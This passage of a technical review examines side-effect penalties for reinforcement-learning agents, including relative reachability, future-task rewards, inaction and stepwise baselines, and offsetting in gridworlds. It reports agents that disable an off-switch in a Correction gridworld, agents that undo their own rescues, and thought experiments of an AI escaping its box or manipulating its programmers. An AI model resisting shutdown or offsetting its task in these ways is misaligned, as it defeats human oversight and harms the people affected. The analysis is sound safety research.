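Another reviewer asked whether the proof would hold for tasks with more complex rewards than 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues expected simple goals to be enough, because an agent that keeps two vases whole can also do a task that needs both. The inequality doesn't depend on the rewards being 1 and 0, though. If the auxiliary reward used the smaller of $V_i(s_T)$ and $V_i(s'_T)$ for any task, the agent still could not earn more than the default does.

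### Equivalence with relative reachability

The filtered reward turns out to be relative reachability in another form. In a deterministic world,

$$\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')} = \min(\gamma^n, \gamma^{n'}) = \gamma^{n'} - \max(0,\, \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n)$$

The last term is the loss of reachability compared with the baseline, which relative reachability adds up. The term before it depends only on the reference agent, so the real agent can't change it. Lindner and colleagues accordingly describe the future-task reward as a deviation measure that rewards similarity to the baseline.

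Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter*, was encouraged that a more principled starting point led to much the same result as earlier methods, and Krakovna was also reassured. The agreement is perhaps less surprising because both approaches start from how easily the agent can reach individual states.

The two differ in how they treat the end of an episode. A penalty charged at every step gives the agent a reason to finish sooner. The future-task reward includes a full-weight amount at the end, equal to what the agent would collect by staying in comparable conditions forever. This removes the incentive to finish sooner in a world where nothing changes by default.

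The proof does not cover the final reward in a changing world, because it gives every step the weight $1-\gamma$ and so assumes that the episode never ends. Suppose that all tasks count fully for the first four steps (numbered 0 to 3), and that only a quarter of the value remains once the human has eaten the sushi. With $\gamma = 0.9$, following the default earns about $0.51\beta$. An agent that could end the episode at step 2 with all its options intact would earn $\beta$, because the final comparison would happen while the sushi was still there. This gain is fairly harmless, since the agent would not have to touch the dish, but it is an interference incentive under the definition.

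### Results in the Sushi gridworld

In the modified Sushi gridworld, the agent with the future-task reward interfered once per episode. When Krakovna and colleagues added the baseline policy, the agent went straight to its goal and never interfered.

The experiments also included four gridworlds that test for side effects. Two contain a vase or a box in the agent's way. The other two are versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent collects coins and may push boxes into positions where they get stuck. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. "Exact" agents keep a separate value for every state and goal, and "neural" agents estimate these values with a small network.

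| Gridworld | No auxiliary reward | Reversibility | Future tasks, no baseline, exact | Future tasks, baseline, exact | Future tasks, no baseline, neural | Future tasks, baseline, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (interference) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 ± 0.07 | 0.05 ± 0.01 |
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.12 ± 0.05 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.22 ± 0.06 |
| Two coins | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 0.53 ± 0.09 |
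| Three coins | 3 | 3 | – | – | 1.04 ± 0.12 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

The exact agents all learned the same policy that was optimal by direct calculation, so their behaviour reflects the incentives and not an accident of learning. Only the neural agents could handle the largest gridworld, because the exact agents ran out of memory on it.

Even with the baseline policy, the neural agents still interfered in about one in twenty episodes. The proof applies to the exact reward, and an agent that misjudges how easily it can reach a state may wrongly estimate that interfering would increase its reward. Adding the baseline policy did not change the side effects in the other four gridworlds. This is a weak test of whether the filter hides real damage, because nothing in those gridworlds changes unless the agent changes it, so the filter had no events to remove.

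The agents had no simulator of the default outcome, so they estimated it from what had happened when they previously took a noop in the same state. If an agent had not yet tried a noop in a state, it assumed that the state would stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues found that this worked about as well as an exact model of the noop.

It probably worked because the rooms are small and the agents explored them for tens of thousands of episodes, starting with entirely random actions. In a larger world, an agent would reach many states in which it had never stood still. Under the assumption, the imagined conveyor belt would then stop with the sushi still on it, and tasks that need the sushi would still give reward. Where the agent lacks experience, the estimate behaves like a fixed baseline and can bring back the interference incentive.

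### The same default on both sides

The baseline policy determines both the reward and what counts as interference, so the proof works for any baseline policy, including a bad one. If the default were to push the dish off the belt, the dish would be beside the belt in the reference world, and tasks that need sushi would give reward. An agent that let the human eat would lose that reward, so it would do better to take the dish. By the test, it would still have no interference incentive.

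The guarantee is thus only as good as the chosen default, which Krakovna and colleagues leave open. They think the default need not be safe, because it represents what would happen anyway and the agent does not cause the bad outcomes that the default filters out. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly describes baselines in the side-effects literature as reference points for measuring impact, not standards of good performance. Lindner and colleagues disagree and think the baseline should be a safe policy. They give the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably leads to a crash.

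The car example shows why the disagreement matters. If the reference car has crashed, every task that needs an intact car gives no reward. The real agent then loses no auxiliary reward by crashing too, even if it does so to save time.

*Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, by Schimpf and Fluri, describes an extreme case in which a second, hostile AI system will wreck the world unless the first one prevents it. In the reference world nobody prevents it, so the reference agent can no longer reach any reasonable goal and the auxiliary reward falls to zero, even if the real agent has stopped the hostile system. From then on, the real agent maximizes its task reward with no protection against side effects. Schimpf and Fluri offer this as a hypothesis and ran no experiments, but it follows from the formula, since $\gamma^{\max(n,\,n')}$ is zero whenever $n'$ is infinite.

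They also complain that the method doesn't guarantee which side effects it prevents. The no-reward test can't provide that guarantee, because an auxiliary reward of zero passes the test, since every policy then earns the same reward.

### Control incentives

Unlike an interference incentive, which concerns the agent's policy as a whole, the *instrumental control incentive* used in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) concerns one chosen part of the world. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a part of the world if the agent's total reward would change were it able to set that part independently. The incentive can exist only if the agent's action can affect that part and that part can affect the reward.

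They remove the incentive by computing the reward as if that part of the world had developed under a default action or policy. In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the designer computes the reward as if the person were still on the path, the agent gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

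In the sushi example, the future-task reward with the baseline policy creates a control incentive but no interference incentive. The reward depends on the dish for as long as the dish would be there by default. Without this dependence, the agent would have no reason to avoid knocking the dish onto the floor, so a penalty for side effects needs to create some control incentive over the things it protects.

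Farquhar and colleagues also found that removing an incentive may not remove the behaviour. In a simulated recommendation system, users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the system's incentive to shape their preferences slowed this change, but even random recommendations caused some change. Likewise, the agent without a penalty in the 2019 Sushi gridworld apparently pushed the dish off the belt occasionally, although it had no incentive to.

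### Adding the task back

The test removes the task reward, which real agents have. In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan pointed out that the definition covers only the best policy under the auxiliary reward, not how that reward ranks other policies. An agent with a task will usually follow one of those other policies. Krakovna agreed, and called the definition a candidate that was not quite right.

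A contrived reward can pass this test and still encourage interference. Suppose the agent earns 10 at each step when the world is exactly as it would be by default, and otherwise earns 1 if the dish is uneaten. The default earns the maximum of 10 at every step, so this reward passes the test. But an agent with a goal across the room has to move, which makes the world different from the default. It then loses the 10 whatever it does with the sushi, and can still earn 1 per step by keeping the dish from the human.

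The filtered future-task reward does better than the test requires because its limit applies to each task separately. Once the human has eaten the sushi in the reference world, no policy earns credit for a task that needs it, even if the agent has left its default position to do its job.

The penalty can still give a bad result when combined with a task. In the example of a vase on a conveyor belt, the proof guarantees that an agent without a task reward can do no better than let the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for saving the vase takes it off the belt, collects the reward, and then puts it back so that the world returns to its default course.

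## Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted

The future-task reward avoids interference because it compares the agent with a reference agent that has followed the default from the start. If the default is to do nothing, the reference state is the inaction baseline. Researchers proposed this comparison several years before the sushi example, but their purpose was to limit what a very powerful AI would do to the world even if its designers had given it a bad goal.

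### From a wire to a passive policy

An early version appears in Stuart Armstrong's post *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). A "master" AI can take only one action, which is to write the source code of a second AI, the "disciple". The code passes through a wire, where a random event has a small chance of erasing it. The master's goal is for the disciple to make up to a thousand paperclips, but the master also receives a penalty that depends on how much the future in which the code gets through differs from the future in which the event erases it.

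The random event makes the comparison definite. An AI could fail to exist in many ways, and each would leave a somewhat different world. Erasure in the wire is one specific event that could really happen, so the AI can estimate what would follow from it.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, developed the idea further. In their version the signal that switches the AI on passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They write $X$ for the signal getting through and $\neg X$ for the gas blocking it, and the AI maximizes

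$$U = u - \mu R$$

where $u$ measures success at the task, $R$ measures how far the world given $X$ differs from the world given $\neg X$, and $\mu$ is a weight that does the job of $\beta$. They put an upper limit on $u$ and none on $R$, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact by an enormous gain on its task. The chance of a blocked signal can be as small as the designer likes, because the probability of an outcome *given* $\neg X$ does not depend on how likely $\neg X$ is.

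One of their proposals for $R$ describes the world by millions or billions of assorted variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $V_w$ stands for the values of all these variables in a world $w$, then

$$R = \max_w \left| P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X) \right|$$

which is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values. The designer has to leave out variables tied directly to the switch. The AI's own electricity consumption, for instance, would differ between the two worlds however little the AI did.

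"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, brought the comparison to inaction into reinforcement learning in 2016. On AXRP, Krakovna credited the paper with introducing the comparison, although Armstrong's post already contained it. Amodei and colleagues had noticed that an agent penalized for its distance from the initial state would resist natural changes and the actions of other agents, a problem later named the interference incentive. They suggested comparing the future under the agent's current policy with the future under a hypothetical policy, $\pi_{null}$, in which the agent is very passive. A robot following $\pi_{null}$ might stand in place without moving any motors. The relative reachability experiments use a simple form of this policy, in which the agent takes only noops from the first step.

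### Three meanings of inaction

"The agent did nothing" can mean that nobody ever switched it on, that it was on but took only noop actions, or that it followed some default policy. In a gridworld with a noop action, all three can give the same baseline. In other environments the baselines differ, mostly because people respond differently to each case.

Armstrong and Levinstein point out in a footnote that if an AI fails to start, its owners will probably try again. If they succeed a minute later, the world given $\neg X$ contains the same AI doing the same things a minute later. $R$ could then be small even if the AI took over the stock exchange, because it would have done so in both worlds. The comparison works only if the baseline is a world in which later attempts also fail or nobody makes them. Armstrong and Levinstein refer to methods for making the AI disregard such attempts but do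 not work them out.

Another difficulty is that an AI can influence what happens around it just by being on, even if it does nothing, as Lindner and colleagues note. A waiter may wait for a robot whose lights are on, but wheel it out of the way if it is switched off. Armstrong and Levinstein propose sealing the AI in a box so that people can't tell whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from the AI's decisions.

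People may also replace an idle AI. Naiff and Goel suggest that, for a system that produces text, doing nothing could mean returning an empty string. A user who receives an empty reply will usually ask again or go to another system. If the other system would have deleted the user's files, the files are missing from the baseline, and the original system can delete them without penalty.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how an AI might edit its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had taken the null action. Programmers would presumably look for a fault in an idle AI, so the AI could reduce its penalty by making them look for one that does not exist.

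A default policy is useful where idleness is dangerous or where the agent has no noop action. Krakovna and colleagues point out that switching an agent off is hard to express as a policy in an environment without one. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting from a policy known to be safe but not very effective, and improving on it. Another possible default is to hand every decision to a human. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* attributes that proposal to a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, where it serves as a standard for the agent's performance rather than as a baseline state of the world. As an impact baseline, it would include whatever the human would have done, so the agent would be penalized only for effects beyond those of a human doing the same job.

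Somebody has to design a richer default for each setting. Noops need much less design, which is probably why the experiments use them. Krakovna said on AXRP that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but not in the real world, and called this one of the obstacles to using such penalties in realistic settings.

### The sushi again

In the four-state model of the conveyor belt, the dish is on its starting square (B), further along the belt (M), off the belt (O) or eaten (E). With noops as the default, the human eats the dish in the baseline, so the baseline state is E from then on. The table gives the relative reachability deviation at each step after the meal would have taken place. The row with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ assumes that pushing the dish back onto the belt takes one step and that the dish then takes one more step to reach the human.

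| Baseline and measure | Human has eaten | Dish is beside the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, losses only, undiscounted | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Inaction, losses only, undiscounted | 0 | 0 |
| Inaction, losses only, $\gamma_r = 0.99$ | 0 | about 0.005 |
| Inaction, all differences, undiscounted | 0 | 1/2 |

The agent now gets no penalty for letting the human eat, whichever function the designer uses, because the actual state and the baseline are the same. The penalty can't go below zero, so the agent has no reason to touch the dish.

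Taking the dish leaves the agent in O, from which it can reach M, O and E, whereas from E it could reach only E. It has therefore gained access to two states and lost access to none. The penalty is 0 with truncation, which ignores gains, and 2/4 with the absolute value, which counts them.

With undiscounted truncation, the agent neither gains nor loses by taking the sushi. The inaction baseline has removed the incentive to interfere, but the penalty does not discourage interference that helps with the task. If the shortest route to the goal ran through the dish, this agent would push it off the belt to save a single move. It could even hold on to the dish indefinitely without penalty, because it could still hand it over at any time. The person left without lunch would presumably consider this a side effect.

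Discounting restores a small penalty. From O, the meal is two steps away, so its reachability is $\gamma_r^2$, compared with 1 in the baseline. The average loss over four states is $(1-\gamma_r^2)/4$, or about 0.005 when $\gamma_r = 0.99$. The loss is the same before the meal, when the dish in the baseline is still on the belt. On the five-move route that interferes, the dish spends four steps beside the belt, so the total penalty is about $0.02\beta$. Using the absolute value instead gives a total of $\beta$ on the same route, because it adds 1/2 at each of the last two steps.

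A total of $0.02\beta$ is enough to decide between two otherwise equal routes, but not much more. At $\beta = 100$ the agent would give up at most 2 units of reward to leave the dish alone, while reaching the goal earns 50.

All the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues combined with the inaction baseline scored near 1 in the 2019 Sushi gridworld. Both routes took five moves, so any penalty on interference, however small, would produce that score. In the modified version of 2020, the route that interfered was longer, so even an agent with no penalty left the dish alone. Interfering was not the faster route in either version. The results are therefore good evidence that the inaction baseline removes the penalty's incentive to interfere, but they show little about whether it would protect the sushi when interfering is faster.

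The model predicts that an undiscounted agent that counts only losses will be indifferent between the routes, like the agent without a penalty, which scored 0.8, but Krakovna and colleagues report that discounting made little difference in this gridworld. The layout may explain part of this mismatch. If the agent keeps walking down, it pushes the dish against the bottom wall and can't get underneath to push it back. The meal is then permanently out of reach, so even the undiscounted measure registers the loss. The learning method may also have contributed, because the agents began by treating every state as unreachable from every other and corrected this as they explored. Early in training, a removed dish would therefore have looked like a permanent loss.

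### Harms that the default outcome hides

With this baseline, the agent receives no penalty for damage once that damage would have happened anyway, even if the agent caused it. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt would fall and break at step 10, and the agent smashes it at step 4 to get past. The agent receives a penalty at steps 4 to 9. The penalty stops at step 10 because the vase is then broken in the baseline too. If the vase had been on a table, where it would have stayed intact, the agent would have received the penalty at 97 steps of a 100-step episode instead of six.

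That seems reasonable for a vase nobody could have saved, but less reasonable when the agent itself has saved something it could then destroy. For example, an agent might be sent to put out a fire in a house that burns to ash in the baseline. If the agent puts out the fire and then smashes the furniture, relative reachability with truncation gives a penalty of zero, because every state with intact furniture is also unreachable in the baseline. With the absolute value, smashing the furniture lowers the penalty, because it brings the house closer to its baseline state.

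The car that crashes if the agent does nothing is a more ordinary case. Lindner and colleagues observe that it can arise with this baseline when the agent takes over from a human driver, because the car is already moving in the initial state. Krakovna and colleagues, discussing the stepwise inaction baseline, note that the agent could then spill coffee in the car without penalty. After such a handover, the same is true of a baseline in which the agent never acted.

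The penalty misses more damage the longer the agent has been running and the more would have gone wrong without it. For a cleaning robot switched on for an hour in a quiet flat, the baseline is almost identical to the flat as the robot found it. The penalty misses far more when an agent has run a power station for a year, because without an operator the station would have shut down or failed long ago.

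### Simulating a history that did not happen

To compute the baseline at step $t$, the agent has to predict $t$ steps of a world it has never observed. Krakovna and colleagues gave their agent a perfect simulator and left the problem of doing without one to later work. An imperfect model's predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go. If each one-step prediction has a 99% chance of being right and mistakes never cancel out, the prediction for step 100 has about a 37% chance of being right. Chance events and chaotic systems such as the weather make prediction even harder.

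The agent also has little opportunity to notice mistakes in its simulation. It can check a prediction about the next step by standing still once and looking, but after an hour in the restaurant it can't check what the place would have looked like without it. If the simulation wrongly leaves the sushi on the belt, the agent would again have an incentive to interfere.

Another technical problem is that the penalty depends on how much time has passed, whereas standard reinforcement learning assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action. Suppose the dish is beside the belt and the penalty counts all differences. At step 3, the dish in the baseline is still on the belt. The agent can reach the same states from there as from the actual state, so the deviation is 0. At step 5, the human in the baseline has eaten and the deviation is 1/2, although nothing in the actual room has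 moved.

An agent that sees only the room can't learn the right value for that state, because the value depends on the baseline. If the world is deterministic and always starts in the same state, the designer can fix this by adding a clock to the state, since the time then determines the baseline. But in a 20-step episode, the table of values then needs up to 20 entries for each state of the room instead of one, and the agent has to learn each entry separately.

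### The vase that goes back on the belt

The best-known fault of the inaction baseline is that it can reward the agent for undoing its own task. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in their Vase gridworld, the version of the conveyor belt in which a vase breaks if it reaches the end. Each episode runs for 20 steps. The agent earns 50 when it removes the vase from the belt, and moving around costs it nothing. The designer wants the agent to take the vase off the belt and leave it off.

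The four-state model also describes this world, with "broken" in place of "eaten". Suppose the agent takes the vase off at step 2, the vase in the baseline breaks at step 4, and the penalty counts all differences. If the vase stays off the belt, the deviation is 1/2 at each of the 17 steps from 4 to 20, so the total penalty is $8.5\beta$. If the agent puts the vase back so that it breaks at step 8, the deviation is 1/2 at only four steps, and the total penalty is $2\beta$. In both cases the agent has already collected the 50.

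Lowering the weight does not help. Once the agent has received the reward, only the penalty affects its choice, so it gains by putting the vase back at any $\beta$ above zero. A very high weight is worse in another way, because once $2\beta$ exceeds 50 the agent does better to leave the vase on the belt from the start. The agent is penalized at every step for one past action. Tong and colleagues chose the stepwise inaction baseline instead to avoid these repeated penalties.

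The experiments bear this out. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0.98 on the scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. With the inaction baseline, the result depended on the deviation measure:

| Deviation measure | Behaviour with the inaction baseline |
|---|---|
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Leaves the vase off the belt |
| Unreachability, discounted | Puts it back |
| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | Leaves the vase off the belt |
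| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | Puts it back |
| Relative reachability, all differences | Puts it back, with or without discounting |
| Attainable utility, losses only, discounted | Sometimes leaves it off |
| Attainable utility, all differences, discounted | Puts it back |

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the mixed result for attainable utility to convergence problems in learning. Discounted unreachability and discounted relative reachability with truncation both scored 0. The researchers kept the best of eight weights for each penalty, so none of the eight can have prevented the behaviour. In the model, the penalty from discounted relative reachability with truncation is only about $0.005\beta$ per step here, so a very small penalty is enough to make the agent undo a rescue.

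Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation avoids the problem because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so incurs no penalty, leaving the agent nothing to offset. For the same reason, it does not penalize taking the sushi. The vase and sushi environments are physically alike until the final event, and the penalty does not depend on the task, so a measure that penalizes removing the dish also penalizes saving the vase. With this baseline, the designer can have a penalty on interference or an agent that leaves the rescued vase alone, but not both, unless the task reward itself determines what the agent does.

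Lindner and colleagues trace the fault to what designers leave out of the reward. A designer rewards the moment of success, here taking the vase off the belt, but the purpose of the task is its consequence, an unbroken vase. Nobody can assign a reward to every consequence except in the simplest tasks. The agent therefore gets no reward for the consequences, while the penalty counts each of them as a departure from the default.

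People have raised this worry since the baseline was first proposed. In a comment on *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a reader imagined an AI that answers a question about a computer program. The answer makes the questioner sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI then breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. Arbital has a similar case, in which an AI cures cancer with minimum impact and then takes steps to keep the world's annual death statistics constant. Both thought experiments involve systems far more capable than a gridworld agent, but the incentive is the same one that leads the gridworld agent to put the vase back on the belt.

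Some offsetting is desirable, as when an agent closes a door that it had to open. But offsetting becomes more dangerous the longer the agent waits. Naiff and Goel point out that the baseline favors undoing changes regardless of the harm this may do, and that by the time an agent undoes an old change, people may have made decisions that depend on it.

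## Comparing with a world in which the agent skipped only its last action

At every step, the *stepwise inaction baseline* compares the world with one in which the agent skipped only its latest action. This removes the incentive to put a rescued vase back on the belt.

### How the comparison works

The agent computes the penalty at step $t$ as follows:

1. It takes the state before its last action, $s_{t-1}$, which includes the results of everything it has done so far.
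2. It works out where a noop would have led from there. This is the baseline, $s_t^{(t-1)}$.
3. It measures how far the actual state $s_t$ deviates from that baseline.

At the next step it starts again from $s_t$.

Suppose the sushi is one square from the human and the agent takes a step towards its goal. The belt moves and the human eats the sushi. This would also have happened if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. The same is true of any event that the last action did not influence, however long the agent has been running.

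In a deterministic world, this comparison removes the interference incentive. A noop leads to exactly the baseline state, so its penalty is zero, the lowest possible. An agent without a task therefore can't do better than doing nothing. Unlike with the inaction baseline, a noop's penalty is still zero in the middle of an episode, after the agent has moved things around for its task.

The agent also gets only one penalty for each action. When it takes the vase off the belt, it gets the penalty and the reward at the same step. One step later the vase is off the belt in both states, so the penalty is zero, and putting the vase back would be a new departure from doing nothing. In the Vase gridworld of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent left the vase off the belt under every penalty that used this baseline, including penalties that had led it to put the vase back when they used the inaction baseline.

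The stepwise baseline is also easier to compute because it depends only on the previous state. The agent doesn't have to keep track of time or simulate a long history that never took place.

Each baseline rests on a different assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The assumption behind this one, as Turner and colleagues describe it, is that processes keep rearranging the world in response to the agent. For example, if a robot clears a restaurant table and a waiter then lays it again, the next baseline includes the newly laid table.

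### Testing one design choice at a time

Turner and colleagues used this baseline in their attainable utility penalty, which compares the value of each goal after an action with its value after a noop. They add up the differences, divide by the sum of the values after a noop so that the size of the goals' rewards does not matter, and multiply the result by the weight $\lambda$.

To find out which parts of the method mattered, Turner and colleagues ran an ablation study, in which they changed one design choice at a time. They used five gridworlds:

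- **Options**: the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
- **Damage**: a person paces back and forth across the agent's path.
- **Correction**: an off-switch ends the episode after two steps unless the agent disables it.
- **Offset**: the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and could then put it back.
- **Interference**: a pallet moves towards a human, and the agent can block it.

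In all but the first, something changes without the agent. An episode lasted at most 20 steps. Completing the task earned 1 point, and causing the side effect lowered a hidden score by 2. The penalty used 30 randomly generated goals, whose values an agent had learned over 6,000 episodes. Most of the agents then planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the room. The exceptions were the agent without a penalty and a "model-free" agent, which learned by trial and error and compared its action with a single noop.

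| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method (stepwise baseline) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Model-free version | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Stepwise baseline, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
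| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Only the agent with the starting-state baseline blocked the pallet. The agent without a penalty left it alone, so the penalty created the behavior, as in the Sushi gridworld. This result adds to the sushi experiments because the goals were random and the agent planned with a perfect model, so a learning error is an unlikely explanation. However, the result comes from one small room, chosen because it could reveal the problem.

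The starting-state agent also disabled its off-switch. Turner and colleagues attribute this to delayed effects, but a reason Turner gave later seems to fit better. In a comment on Krakovna's 2020 post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (signed Vika), Turner discussed a baseline that uses the current state. The agent is running in that state, so accepting shutdown counts as a very large change. The agent is also running in the starting state, so the same reasoning applies to that baseline. Shutdown is then another event that would happen anyway and that the agent gains by preventing.

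Krakovna and colleagues found the opposite in their version of this gridworld, where the agent left the switch alone under every penalty that used the starting-state baseline. They suggest this was because disabling the switch is irreversible. The two groups trained their agents differently, and neither result shows how a fixed baseline affects shutdown in general.

### Effects that arrive later

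A comparison over one step can miss delayed harm. In their 2020 paper on future tasks, Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline. One step later, it is already falling and would keep falling if the agent did nothing, so when it hits the ground, it breaks in the baseline too. A penalty based only on whether the vase is whole is therefore zero at every step.

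Relative reachability can do better in this case. If nobody can catch the vase, every state in which it stands safely upstairs becomes unreachable as soon as it is dropped, so the measure counts the loss immediately. But it misses harm that the agent could still prevent. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, it has lost nothing yet, because it can take the vase off again at the next step. When the vase reaches the end and breaks, a noop at that step would have had the same result, so the measure doesn't count the loss then either.

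The off-switch has the same problem. Turner and colleagues consider a goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. If the agent disables the switch at the first step, the one-step penalty is only 1, because after a noop the agent could still have disabled it at the second step. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. The model-free agent failed Correction because the one-step penalty was so small.

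The remedy is to use *inaction rollouts*, in which the agent simulates a series of noops from both the actual state and the baseline, then compares the results. The vase on the belt breaks in the rollout from the actual state but not in the one from the baseline. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later time, and found that changing the rollout length made little difference in their gridworlds. A single comparison is simple, but it misses anything that happens after that time.

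Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the rollouts at every future step. They replace the value $V_x(s)$ of each state or goal $x$ with a *rollout value*:

$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k V_x(I^k(s))$$

Here $I(s)$ is the state after one noop from $s$, and $I^k(s)$ is the state after $k$ noops. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to 1. In a deterministic world, the agent can compute this recursively:

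$$RV_x(s) = (1-\gamma)V_x(s) + \gamma\, RV_x(I(s))$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the agent puts a vase on the belt two steps before it breaks. Let $V$ be 1 while an intact vase is still attainable and 0 afterwards. Along the rollout from the actual state, $V$ takes the values $1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots$, so the rollout value is $0.1 \times (1 + 0.9) = 0.19$. In the baseline, the vase stays safe and the rollout value is 1. The deviation is therefore $1 - 0.19 = 0.81$ as soon as the agent puts the vase on the belt.

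In general, a permanent loss $k$ steps ahead gives a deviation of $\gamma^k$. A penalty of 1 at the moment of breakage would have the same value when discounted back to the time of the action, so the rollout applies the penalty earlier without changing its discounted size.

The recursion printed in the paper is slightly different:

$$RV(s) = (1-\gamma)(V(s) + \gamma RV(I(s)))$$

This formula multiplies later values by $1-\gamma$ again at every step and does not match the paper's own sum. In the example, it would give 0.109 for the doomed vase and about 0.110 for the safe one, so the deviation would be less than 0.001. A designer who copied it would get almost no penalty for delayed harm.

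In the four-state model of the belt, the agent can no longer reach two of the four states once the object is eaten or broken, so with rollouts, a loss two steps ahead gives a deviation of $2 \times 0.81 / 4 = 0.405$. The table uses undiscounted relative reachability for $V$.

| What happens | One step only | Rollouts, losses only | Rollouts, all differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human eats while the agent walks past | 0 | 0 | 0 |
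| The agent takes the dish two steps before the meal | 0 | 0 | 0.405 |
| The agent puts a vase on the belt two steps before it breaks | 0 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| The vase then breaks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty counts all differences, rescuing a vase two steps before it breaks adds $0.405\beta$. Putting it back two steps before the end adds another $0.405\beta$, so offsetting the rescue increases the total penalty.

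However, a single penalty protects the sushi less well. Under the inaction baseline, an agent that took the dish would get a penalty of $0.5\beta$ at every step after the meal, whereas under the stepwise baseline it gets a penalty of $0.405\beta$ once. If taking the dish helps with the task, the agent has less reason to leave it alone, especially in a long episode.

Rollouts also bring back some of the prediction problem, because the agent again has to simulate many steps, though it starts from its present situation. The recursion assumes a deterministic world, which Krakovna and colleagues give as the reason they could not run it in the off-switch gridworld.

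### The open door and the red light

With rollouts, the agent receives a penalty when it sets harm in motion. Even if it can still prevent the harm, it has no reason to, because doing so would not remove the penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to go from a house to a store. It must open the door to get out. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by closing the door before it goes on to the store, which takes one more step.

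When the agent opens the door, the rollout simulates what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. The vase breaks in the rollout, so the agent gets a penalty even if it is about to close the door. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so walking away to the store adds no further penalty.

Suppose that reaching the store earns a reward of 1, that $\gamma = 0.9$, and that the penalty for a broken vase is $p$. The penalty counts only losses and ignores everything except the vase. The table gives the total discounted reward for each course of action.

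| Course of action | Stepwise baseline with rollouts | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Go and leave the door open | $0.9 - 0.9p$ | $0.9 - 0.9p$ |
| Close the door and go | $0.81 - 0.9p$ | 0.81 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent leaves the door open if $p$ is below 1 and stays at home if $p$ is above 1. No weight makes it close the door. If the penalty counts all differences, closing the door is even less attractive, because saving the vase then counts as a change from the default. With the inaction baseline, the agent closes the door whenever $p$ is above 0.1.

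Krakovna's post describes a more serious case. An agent has to drive a car to the end of a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps its speed unless the agent acts. Further along is a red light, where a pedestrian is crossing. The agent gets the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. At the light, driving on is the default, so it adds no penalty, while braking probably would. Under the inaction baseline, the agent has a reason to stop because its effects are compared with those of a car that never left.

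Stuart Armstrong commented that this makes the stepwise penalty inconsistent over time. Stopping at the light prevents a death when compared with the world in which the car never left. But at the light, the agent compares stopping with skipping only that action, so it counts stopping as a departure from what would happen anyway.

Armstrong also thought the example showed that the penalty has to take some account of what things mean, since killing a pedestrian is bad and making a pigeon fly off the road is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should make this distinction, because hitting the pedestrian removes far more options than scaring the pigeon, and that the baseline should give the agent a reason to undo either effect. Krakovna seems right about the baseline, since even a measure that valued the pedestrian correctly would give the agent no reason to brake here.

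Closing the door and stopping the car are both offsetting, since each counteracts something the agent did earlier. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for all offsetting, so the agent no longer puts the rescued vase back on the belt, but it also leaves the door open. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommended running the baseline policy from the start of the episode, although they had favored the stepwise baseline a year earlier.

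### How the future-task reward brings interference back

There is another reason for that recommendation, which follows from a derivation by Rohin Shah. In a deterministic world, the filtered future-task reward for a goal $g$ is its reachability from the baseline state $s'$, minus any reachability that the agent has lost in the actual state $s$. Shah averaged this over all goals. If every state is equally likely to be the goal, the average loss is relative reachability, and the result is

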